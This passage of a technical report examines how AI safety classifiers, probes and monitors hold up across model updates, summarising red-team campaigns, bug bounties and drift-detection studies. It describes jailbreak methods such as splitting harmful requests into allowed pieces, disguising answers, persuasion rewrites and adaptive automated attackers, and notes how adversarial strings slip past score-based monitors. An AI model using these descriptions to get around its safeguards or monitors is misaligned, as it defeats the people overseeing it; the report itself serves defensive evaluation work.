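| New threshold from fresh harmless prompts | 0.96 to 1.02 |
| Old threshold's rank in live traffic, 1% harmful before and after | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| Old threshold's rank in live traffic, 1% harmful before and 5% after | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| New feature statistics from the probe's training prompts | 1.01 to 1.71 |
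| New feature statistics from live traffic, 1% harmful | 4.7 to 24.4 |
| New activations mapped onto old ones by regression | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cells |
| New activations mapped onto old ones by rotation | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in six of nine cells |

Resetting the threshold was the simplest and most reliable repair. The developer runs 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and picks the threshold that flags 1% of them. The developer needs the prompts themselves, because their old scores don't show how the new model will score them. The prompts also have to resemble the traffic the threshold is meant for. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which a reset on a different kind of traffic left the share of harmless prompts flagged off target.

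The reset does not always restore the old detection rate. After the Mistral 7B base-to-instruct update, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update. In the cells for other models, detection stayed close to its old level or rose above it. No update in the nine cells had made the layer too permissive, so these results do not show how much detection a reset recovers when that happens.

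Tampering with the reference set of stored harmless prompts can undo a reset, so the developer needs to control where those prompts come from and who can change them. The developer should also keep labelled harmful test prompts separately.

The second repair uses live traffic, so the developer does not have to keep a collection of harmless prompts. The developer measures what share of traffic scored above the old threshold and sets a new threshold that the same share exceeds. This works only if the mix of traffic stays the same. Suppose 1,000 requests include 10 harmful ones, and the probe flags 1% of harmless requests and 40% of harmful ones, or about 10 harmless and 4 harmful requests. If 50 of every 1,000 requests are harmful after the update, the old rates would produce about 30 flags, but the developer would raise the threshold to keep the total at about 14.

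When harmful traffic rose from 1% to 5% in the tests, the probe caught 21% to 23% of harmful prompts on one dataset and about 32% on the other. At 25% harmful traffic, it caught at most 7%. The layer therefore weakens as attacks increase, and the only change ordinary users would notice is fewer needless blocks.

Before weighting an activation, the probe subtracts that activation's average over the training prompts and divides by its standard deviation. The third repair recalculates both numbers on the new model. It worked fairly well with the original training prompts, half of which were harmful. With live traffic, which is mostly harmless, it was worse than doing nothing in eight of the nine cells. The share of harmful prompts affects the averages. For example, if an activation averages 0 on harmless prompts and 2 on harmful ones, its average is 1 over the training prompts but close to 0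 over live traffic. A typical harmless prompt is well below the first average but about equal to the second, so it gets a higher score when the repair uses live traffic.

The last repair maps the new model's activations onto the old model's, so that the old probe can still be used. The developer runs the same prompts through both models and fits a map between the two sets of activations, either by regression or by a rotation. Duan found that such a map repaired all 111 of the damaged probes tested, as measured by AUROC. In Shire and Kim's cells, the map also preserved AUROC, which the update had barely changed, but it often left the false-positive rate wrong. A developer whose probe no longer ranks inputs correctly could use a map to restore the ranking, but would still have to measure the false-positive rate and probably reset the threshold.

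### Keeping the written rules the same

A developer can also try to hold the rules constant. An ordinary classifier learns the rules indirectly, from thousands of examples that people labelled according to them, so changing the rules requires more labelling and training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a classifier that instead receives the rules together with the content, reasons about how the rules apply, and returns a verdict.

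OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the online-safety organization ROOST, recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens with instructions, definitions, criteria and borderline examples. Longer policies can work, but putting several policies in one prompt slightly reduces accuracy. Because the rules are ordinary text, developers can share them separately from the model. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) accompanied a set of ready-written policies for developers.

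OpenAI values the approach mainly because it makes rules easy to change. It often launches a new model with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. A developer could keep the rules constant by leaving the text unchanged, but this would be the wrong goal if the rules no longer suited the model. Anthropic decided this was true of its biology rules for Fable 5.

The accuracy figures depend heavily on the test. One OpenAI test counts an item as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every policy. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 43.6% on this test, close to the larger one's 46.3%, and the general models they were built from scored about 32%. These scores look low partly because of the scoring rule. If each item came with five policies and mistakes were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would score about 47%.

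Both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 79% to 83% on two simpler tests, measured by F1, which combines detection rate and precision. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than one that reasons from a policy.

Reading a policy also takes time. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model with other guards on six tests. The researchers work at the bank Capital One and were developing a competing guard.

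| Guard | Average F1 | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 75% | 0.8 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 79% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low reasoning | 91% | 8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium reasoning | 90% | 22 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high reasoning | 82% | 63 |

The two faster guards have fixed rules built into their weights. More reasoning made gpt-oss-safeguard slower without making it more accurate, and the highest setting was clearly worse. Even the lowest setting takes eight seconds, which is a long time to delay every answer.

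OpenAI filters content with small classifiers first so that its internal version has less to process, but safety reasoning has still used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches.

### The same rules can produce different decisions

A model's decisions can change even when the text of its policy stays the same. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked language models to judge, under a written policy, whether an AI agent had behaved safely. The researchers then reworded the policy, and three people confirmed that each new version meant the same thing. Depending on the model and the kind of rewording, this changed up to about 10% of verdicts, on top of the changes that occurred when they reran the same prompt. The most capable model they tested showed no extra changes overall.

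The models did respond to real changes in the rules. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. But pairs of models that read the same policy agreed on only 63% to 88% of cases, so a developer who replaces the model that reads the policy may change which cases are judged unsafe, even if the policy stays the same.

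A guard can also ignore part of its policy. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took content that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy, and checked whether the verdict changed to safe. DynaGuard, a guard built to follow custom policies, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. A small general-purpose model did so in 64% of cases, and a version of that model that reasons before answering did so in 82%. Reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%. The researchers did not run these tests on gpt-oss-safeguard.

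Two studies outside safety suggest that replacing the judging model can matter more than changing its instructions. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), successive versions of Claude Opus reviewed the same 24 scientific papers. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Across several changes to the instructions and software, each model's acceptance rate moved by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions was always at least 43. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which covers three families of open models, replacing a judge with a newer version changed the choice of the top 30% of items by 12 to 35 percentage points more than running the same version twice did.

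These results are a reason to keep the policy-reading model fixed when the protected model changes. Because it reads text rather than activations, an operator can keep running the same copy of an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard. If the operator does replace it, comparing individual decisions is more informative than comparing totals. *RADE* (2026) defines a simple measure of the change between two versions:

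D = P( g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x) )

Here *g*₁(*x*) and *g*₂(*x*) are the actions that the old and new systems take on request *x*, such as answering, refusing or sending it to a reviewer. If each system flags 10 of the same 1,000 harmless requests, with no overlap, both have a false-positive rate of 1%, but *D* is 2%. This gives the developer 20 requests to examine, though *D* does not show which system is right. The framework recommends keeping one set of requests fixed between updates and using another that reflects new traffic.

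### How the methods meet the four meanings of consistency

The table compares the methods with the four things a developer might want to keep constant.

| Method | Same classifier and threshold | Same false-positive rate | Same written rules | Same remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin's fixed scale | Same calibrated thresholds, but the classifier can change | Yes, if harmless traffic stays similar | Only if new training labels follow the old rules | Unknown |
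| Threshold reset on harmless prompts | Same probe, new threshold | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Threshold's rank in live traffic | Same probe, new threshold | Only if the harmful share stays the same | Yes | Rises when attacks increase |
| New feature statistics | Same weights and threshold | Only with a suitable mix of prompts | Yes | Unknown |
| Mapped activations | Same probe and threshold, with a map added | Often not | Yes | Unknown |
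| Fixed policy text | Only if the developer also keeps the model that reads it | No direct control | Yes, but decisions can change | Unknown |

For the probe repairs, "same written rules" means only that the probe was trained on labels that followed those rules. The probe may still apply them differently to the new model.

No method in the table keeps the remaining risk constant, because none measures how many attacks get through or how much harm a successful attack would do. Berlin's scale and the threshold reset can both meet the false-positive target while detection falls, so tests on harmless data alone cannot show that a release is safe enough.

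To find the loss, the developer has to run labelled attacks through each new release at the thresholds it will use. Shire and Kim's check used 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts for each of three categories. That was enough to catch every large drop that their strongest attacks caused, but it often gave a poor estimate of the drop's size. With 50 prompts, a measured detection rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The check protects only the categories it covers, and only while attackers do not know which prompts it contains.

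## What red-teaming has measured

A developer can use a stored set of harmful prompts to check whether a new release still catches them. Red-teamers imitate real attackers, who notice what a safety layer blocks and try something else. Anthropic has published red-team results for several generations of one kind of safety layer, Constitutional Classifiers, so readers can ask how far a result for one version applies to the next.

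### Classifiers trained from written rules

Training starts from a constitution, which lists the kinds of content the safety layer should allow or block. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are blocked. Claude writes many example requests and answers for each kind of content. Anthropic then translates examples into other languages and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also adds a fixed set of harmless requests from a contractor to reduce needless blocks, and trains the classifiers on all of this data. Changing the rules therefore means generating new examples and retraining.

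The original design had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Anthropic built a prototype and invited outsiders to break it, offering up to $15,000 for a single technique that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody found such a technique, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power.

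Anthropic then built a lighter version and tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. These modest increases were measured on a version that had passed only automated tests. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the earlier version, which Anthropic considered impractical.

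In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of its classifiers that blocked questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the demo's eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the week. Anthropic judged one of their techniques to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. The demo was easier to attack than a system in real use, because an automated grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

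### Four versions compared

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, in which an exchange classifier reads the request and the answer together while the model is still writing. This design responds to attackers who had learned to disguise answers and to split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces.

Attacks of this kind also make the model's answers worse. One attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The researchers were worried by this gap because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

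The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the old pair, so the team turned it into a two-stage cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes about a tenth of them to a larger one. Frequent false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because each one leads only to a second check.

In the final version, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. Scoring an answer token by token can raise a false alarm on a single odd token, so training averages the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens. It also gives each position *t* a weight in the training error that depends on the averaged score *z*ₜ:

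weight of position t = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

Positions where the probe sees strong signs of harm get most of the weight. A harmful answer often begins harmlessly, and without this weighting the training would push the probe to score the harmless opening as harmful too. When the probe's score is high enough, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a text classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

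final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the text classifier together caught more stored jailbreaks than either did alone. They ranked attacks less similarly than two text classifiers did, so each could catch some that the other missed.

Human red-teamers attacked all four versions. Cunningham and colleagues count a vulnerability as high-risk when one attack gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

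| Version | Model protected | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 red-team queries | Production traffic refused | Computing cost of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28% |
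| Probe with text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The reduction in compute is large and easy to verify, but the refusal rate improved less than the paper's main comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. However, their own build of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate versions had lower rates than the final one.

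The gain in robustness is uncertain because red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. If the last version were as easy to break as the first, red-teamers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also ran the last two campaigns differently. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, paid relatively more for universal attacks, and gave participants practice questions with their grading criteria. Some of these changes should have made successful attacks more likely, so the comparison may understate the improvement by an unknown amount.

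Red-teamers worked for an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. They had found none in the two-stage cascade either. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### How far a result carries to the next release

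Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) argues that Anthropic's safeguards were strong enough for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Part of the evidence came from the February demo, which tested different classifiers from the ones Anthropic planned to deploy. The report acknowledges that the deployed classifiers were smaller and had a lower false-positive target than those in the demo, and that either change could make them weaker. Real attackers might also ask questions for which the safeguards are easier to bypass, and they would have time to adapt.

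Anthropic replayed jailbreaks from an earlier bounty against its older classifiers and the release candidate for its new system, choosing those that had extracted at least half the detail of an unguarded answer. The older classifiers, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, blocked 93.1% of them. The release candidate blocked 98.3%, so it missed about a quarter as many. But people had developed these attacks against an early version, so the replay did not include attacks designed for the new system.

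Anthropic also tested how well the classifiers could keep up with new attacks. It sorted about 16,000 red-team prompts by date, had language models write variations on the older half, and retrained a classifier on the results. The success rate of the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%, while false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The result is encouraging because the newer attacks were not in the training data, but the people who wrote them were trying to beat the old classifier and had no chance to respond to the retrained one.

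Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that Trajectory Labs, a testing company, had found a way past an earlier version of the safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The company needed five days of work to adapt it to the launch version, and then it succeeded again. A test that replayed the original technique without adapting it would probably have recorded a block.

Sometimes an attack leads a developer to redesign its safeguards, and then earlier results apply even less. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a universal jailbreak that government red-teamers developed against the company's safeguards. (CAISI and AISI are the American and British government institutes that test AI systems.) Anthropic responded by rethinking the safeguards' architecture instead of patching the one weakness.

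OpenAI's replay of old jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra has the same limit as Anthropic's. SecureBio's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra variants was better controlled, because only the safeguards differed.

### One attacker against several models

A developer can avoid some of these problems by running the same adaptive attacker against old and new releases. For the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic built such an attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 trained to help with any request. The attacker had up to 400 turns per run to try to get the target model to complete short hacking tasks. When the safeguards blocked it, it could return to an earlier point in the conversation or start again, and it could break a task into smaller pieces.

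The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do, so Fable 5's low figure is unlikely to reflect a lack of skill. The results are strong evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were much harder for that attacker to beat. The difference may not be as large for other attackers, because Anthropic had also trained the classifiers on attacks from its internal automated red-teamers. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, most of the tasks were simple, and some only required encrypting files on a remote server.

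By September, Anthropic had removed two tasks from the test, added seven, adopted a newer model to catch false successes, and set a standard of eight runs per model, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. Instead of comparing new scores with old ones, Anthropic reran the test on Fable 5 and two other earlier models, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. A separate test measures what share of a fixed set of harmful cyber examples the classifiers flag. Fable 5.1 scored at the top of the scale, so this test can still show a decline but can no longer show an improvement.

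An outside comparison gave a less favourable result for Fable 5.1. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with two kinds of automated attack, using harmful requests that ranged from fraud to child abuse. One, a tree search, writes several versions of a prompt and develops the ones that come closest to working. The other, a persuasion attack, rewrites the request once with a plausible justification and does not use the model's reply.

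| Success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both attacks combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Tree search, counting only prompts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, counting only prompts that got a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The newest model did worst, mainly because of the persuasion attack. Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search mostly disappears without the empty replies. Fable 5 returned empty replies to 44% of all the attack prompts. These might protect users as well as safe answers do, but a developer who later makes the model less reluctant to reply could lose that protection.

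Franco's results are consistent with Anthropic's, which covered only cybersecurity. On cybersecurity requests, the two attacks together succeeded 0.3% of the time against Fable 5, 1.2% against Fable 5.1, and 9.2% against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 mainly on other subjects. On psychological manipulation, the two attacks together succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. It improved on child safety, where the success rate of tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Franco's study did not model production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring, so its figures do not estimate success against the complete deployed systems.

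Franco also changed the attacker between rounds, using an older Qwen model against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and a newer one against Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker could explain part of the increase, though it would not explain why child safety improved. Franco has not rerun Fable 5 with the newer attacker and is more confident in the direction of the change than in its size.

The grading method can change the result. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, the first version of this work, used a majority vote of three AI judges and put the best attack's success rate against Opus 4.8 at 11% to 12%. One of the three judges had accepted nearly everything. The rate fell to 8.5% when there were five judges and four had to agree. If one or two votes were enough, Opus 4.8 would replace Fable 5.1 as the least robust model.

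### What "none found" supports

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. According to the system card, most of this effort targeted a related system. Participants in the public bounty made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8, which was protected by the same text classifier as Fable 5 and by a probe trained on the same data but fitted to Opus 4.8. They found two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. If those failures were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate per submission below about 0.15%, but only for attackers like those who took part.

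A thousand hours is also a fairly short test. In the February 2025 demo, four participants got through every question in about 3,700 hours of combined effort. At that rate, a 1,000-hour test would produce no complete success about a third of the time. The Fable 5 tasks were different and probably harder, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the hours alone do not show that Fable 5's safeguards were stronger.

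The skill of the testers can matter more than the number of attempts. Anthropic gave the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards to the UK AI Security Institute. Within a few hours, the institute's red-teamers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to agentic tasks and sometimes got the model to carry out several harmful steps. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, and testing was still under way at launch. The institute warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the jailbreak took, because its testers had to adapt their methods to long agentic tasks.

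Access also limits what testers can find. Participants in the bounty could not connect their own programs directly to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Customers can use the API, and automated methods have worked elsewhere. UK AISI has introduced one that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to apply a published technique to a system much like Fable 5's and found no universal jailbreak, though it did get answers to some individual questions.

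Rewards affect how hard people try to find jailbreaks and whether they report them. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic calculated that its top payment of $26,000 came to $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours. It also said that evidence of higher prices elsewhere would undermine its bounty programme. Someone who expects to earn more from a cyberattack than from a bounty has a reason to keep a working jailbreak secret. As models become more useful to criminals, a lack of reports becomes weaker evidence that no jailbreak exists.

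The claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak depends on what counts as one. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak soon after launch and that Anthropic said it was not a real one. Amazon researchers also reported a bypass that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. This led to the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes the Amazon bypass as minor because much weaker models could do the same things. Neither case contradicts the claim. But the claim supports only the conclusion that a single technique for unlocking most dangerous tasks was hard to find in the time available. It does not show how many narrower bypasses existed.

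### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Disputes like these led Anthropic to publish a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four axes and five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

| Axis | A jailbreak scores higher when |
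|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works for more kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with language models |
| Discoverability | Attackers can find or obtain the technique more easily |

The scores on the four axes add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been.

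Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored high on capability gain. The same result today would score zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The severity falls because attackers now have better tools, even though the model does the same thing.

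A technique's severity score can also rise while the safety layer stays the same. The technique becomes easier to discover when someone posts it online, and its capability gain grows if it also works on a more capable successor. The score therefore helps a developer decide how urgently to respond, but it is a poor measure of whether the layer has become stronger or weaker between releases. To measure that, the developer would have to score both releases against the same set of outside tools.

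The draft also leaves room for disagreement about which tools attackers really have. The capability gain depends largely on which tools are assumed, and a developer has an interest in a low score for its own model. The Amazon case depended on this question, and Anthropic supported its view by reproducing the results with several other models. A scale used by several companies and governments would be more convincing if someone other than the developer ran that comparison.

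### A protocol for comparing releases

The studies above suggest a way to test a new release against the old one. The parts have different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Part | What the developer does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | Replays the same attacks on both releases, at the thresholds in use | Good for detecting regressions, as in Anthropic's 2025 replay, but it cannot cover new attacks |
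| Fresh adaptive attacks | Runs the same automated attacker, with the same budget, on both releases | Good, from the 400-turn tests, though only for attackers like the one used |
| Equal human effort | Gives testers of both releases the same time, rewards, information and access | Indirect: unequal campaigns were hard to compare, but none of these studies tested an equal one |
| Results per attack type | Reports each attack method and kind of harm separately | Strong, because Franco found large changes in opposite directions |
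| Constant grading | Grades the answers from both releases with the same judges and rules | Strong, because changing the judges changed both the rates and the ranking |

The fixed set works only if the developer keeps it out of training. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on stored jailbreaks, they used only attacks from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. The developer also needs to add harder attacks from time to time, or every new release will score close to 100%. It should then test the old release on the new attacks too, as Anthropic did with its automated attacker.

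Tests should run both releases as complete systems, each with the probe fitted to its own model. Cunningham and colleagues found that software faults outside the classifiers could work as jailbreaks, and a test of the classifiers alone would miss those faults.

Fable 5.1 allows users to look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards often blocked. Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic dismissed one because the new rules permitted finding and patching a flaw. In the other ten, testers had split an attack into requests that were each allowed. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical parts. A developer that reports only attacks that count as successes under the new rules could show an improvement that comes entirely from the rule change. Grading both releases under the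 old rules and then under the new ones would separate the effect of the rule change from any change in the safeguards.

The most expensive part of comparing two releases is testing both with equal human effort. The simplest fair design would have the same red-teamers test both releases during the same weeks, in random order, so that what they learn on one doesn't bias the comparison. But people find high-risk vulnerabilities so rarely that the counts would still be small. If the true rates were those measured for the oldest and newest Constitutional Classifiers, 0.0187 and 0.0051 per 1,000 queries, testers would need roughly a million queries against each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is about five times as many queries as the newest version received. Most developers will learn more by having people find new techniques and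 then having an automated attacker try variations of each one on both releases.

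## Monitoring that can warn before harm

Developers hear about false positives quickly because users often complain about needless refusals. Attackers don't report the harmful answers they get, so most missed attacks stay hidden until someone discovers the damage. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) gives the example of a classifier whose accuracy drops from 95% to 80% with no sign of error in its output. The developer may not find the problem for days or weeks.

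Some signals can arrive before an attack does harm. The classifier's scores may change, the layer may stop catching test prompts known to be harmful, an account may try one disguise after another, or an outside researcher may report a bypass. Confirmed misuse is a late signal, because a criminal campaign has usually been running for a while by the time an investigator finds it in stored conversations.

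### A running comparison of scores

The check on stored prompts described earlier runs once, after a model update. Leong's monitor runs continuously and looks for changes in the traffic. It saves the scores of the first 100 requests, which have to be normal traffic, as a fixed reference. After each new request, it compares the 100 most recent scores with the reference using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two distributions:

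D = maxₓ | F_recent(x) − F_reference(x) |

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of scores at or below *x*. If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 70% of the recent ones are, *D* is at least 0.25.

The monitor makes another comparison with every request, so a threshold suited to a single comparison would eventually cause a false alarm by chance. Leong therefore ran 50 streams of harmless prompts through the monitor, recorded the largest *D* in each, and set the alarm at the 97th percentile of those 50 values. That percentile is close to the highest value, so one or two unusual streams can move the threshold noticeably.

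The tests used four classifiers and five kinds of new traffic. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one new kind. With 20 random orderings and two window sizes (100 and 200 scores), this made 800 runs. The table shows the average number of prompts of the new kind before an alarm. It leaves out long texts containing a harmful passage, one of the five kinds, because the test software cut off that passage in most of them.

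| Classifier | Reworded prompts | Prompts in Singlish | Public jailbreaks | Prompts with attack strings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 24 | 37 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 | 25 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 | 28 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 28 | 8.0% |

The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs, but Leong counts only 694 (86.8%) as valid detections. In the others, the alarm came before the new traffic did, or a matching stream of harmless prompts also triggered an alarm. The average delay was about 40 requests with the smaller window and 46 with the larger one.

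The delays are short because the traffic went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful in a single step, which a large service is unlikely to experience. Each false-alarm rate is the chance of an alarm in a stream of only 500 harmless requests. A service with 10 million requests a day handles 20,000 such streams, so the measured rates would produce roughly 400 to 1,900 false alarms a day. The developer could calibrate the alarm on much longer streams, but that would raise the threshold and make the monitor less sensitive.

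### The scan martingale

Leong also tested a method that needs no separate threshold for each classifier. The scan martingale treats monitoring as a series of bets that the traffic has changed. It compares each new score with 500 stored harmless scores and calculates *p*, the chance that a harmless request would score at least as unusually. It then updates a stake *W*, which starts at 1:

W_new = W_old × 0.3 × p^(−0.7)

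An ordinary score with a *p* of 0.5 cuts the stake roughly in half, while a *p* of 0.01 multiplies it by 7.5. For harmless traffic, *p* is about equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the multiplier averages 1. This makes the bet fair, and the stake should not grow much. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a fair bet ever reaches 1,000 times its starting stake is at most 1 in 1,000.

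The method starts a new bet at every request, keeps the latest 50 running, and raises an alarm when any of them reaches 1,000. Each bet has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm, so 50 bets give at most a 5% chance. This limit covers at most 50 requests because new bets keep starting, so Leong relies on measurement for longer periods.

The scan martingale's measured false alarm rate was 0% to 1% on 200 harmless streams per classifier, compared with 2% to 9.5% for the sliding comparison. But the streams reused the 500 reference scores, which makes false alarms less likely than on new traffic. The scan martingale was much less sensitive for some classifiers. In a test on Llama Guard where harmful prompts gradually rose to 20% of traffic, it raised an alarm in 13% of streams, while the sliding comparison did so in 97%.

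### Adjusting the classifier after an alarm

An alarm shows the developer that the traffic has changed, but not which of the classifier's decisions are now wrong. Leong tested a method, based on conformal prediction, that lets the classifier abstain when it is unsure. For each of 300 labelled examples, the method calculates an error, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. It then sets a cutoff so that about 90% of these errors fall within it. For a new request, the system keeps each label, "harmless" or "harmful", whose error would be within the cutoff. If it keeps one label, that is the verdict. If it keeps both or neither, it abstains, and a person or a slower model can decide.

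After an alarm, the old examples may no longer resemble the traffic, so the system gives each one a weight before recalculating the cutoff:

wᵢ = p_new(xᵢ) / p_old(xᵢ)

An example that is three times as common in the new traffic as in the old gets a weight of 3. The system estimates these weights by training a simple classifier to tell new requests from old ones, and keeps them between 0.1 and 10.

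Leong measured coverage, the share of requests for which the system kept the correct label. On reworded harmful prompts, DeBERTa's coverage fell from 91% to 39.5%, and the weights raised it to 78.5%. The weights did almost nothing for the other three classifiers. Llama Guard's coverage, for example, fell from 89% to 17.5% and recovered only to 19%. They helped so little because the simple classifier could tell old requests from new ones perfectly, so every old example got the minimum weight of 0.1. When all the weights are equal, the adjustment has almost no effect.

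Leong fixed this for public jailbreaks, the only kind of traffic on which the recovery was measured, by compressing each request's representation from thousands of numbers to 32. Llama Guard's coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% and ShieldGemma's from 69% to 89.5%. These gains may be worth less than they seem, because a system that always kept both labels would have 100% coverage without ever reaching a verdict, and Leong did not measure how often the adjusted system abstained. The labelled examples were also all harmless and the new requests all harmful, so the test changed the mix of labels as well as the wording.

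### Successful attacks leave little trace in the scores

A monitor that relies on a classifier's scores has the same weakness as the classifier. Leong selected 22 harmful prompts that DeBERTa had scored as safe because they carried strings produced by an automated search. When these prompts entered the stream, DeBERTa's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. They scored about 0.01, like ordinary harmless requests, so the distribution of scores hardly changed.

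The search had not targeted Llama Guard, which gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78. Its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. These counts are only a rough guide, because all the runs used the same 22 prompts and the test software removed the string from four of them.

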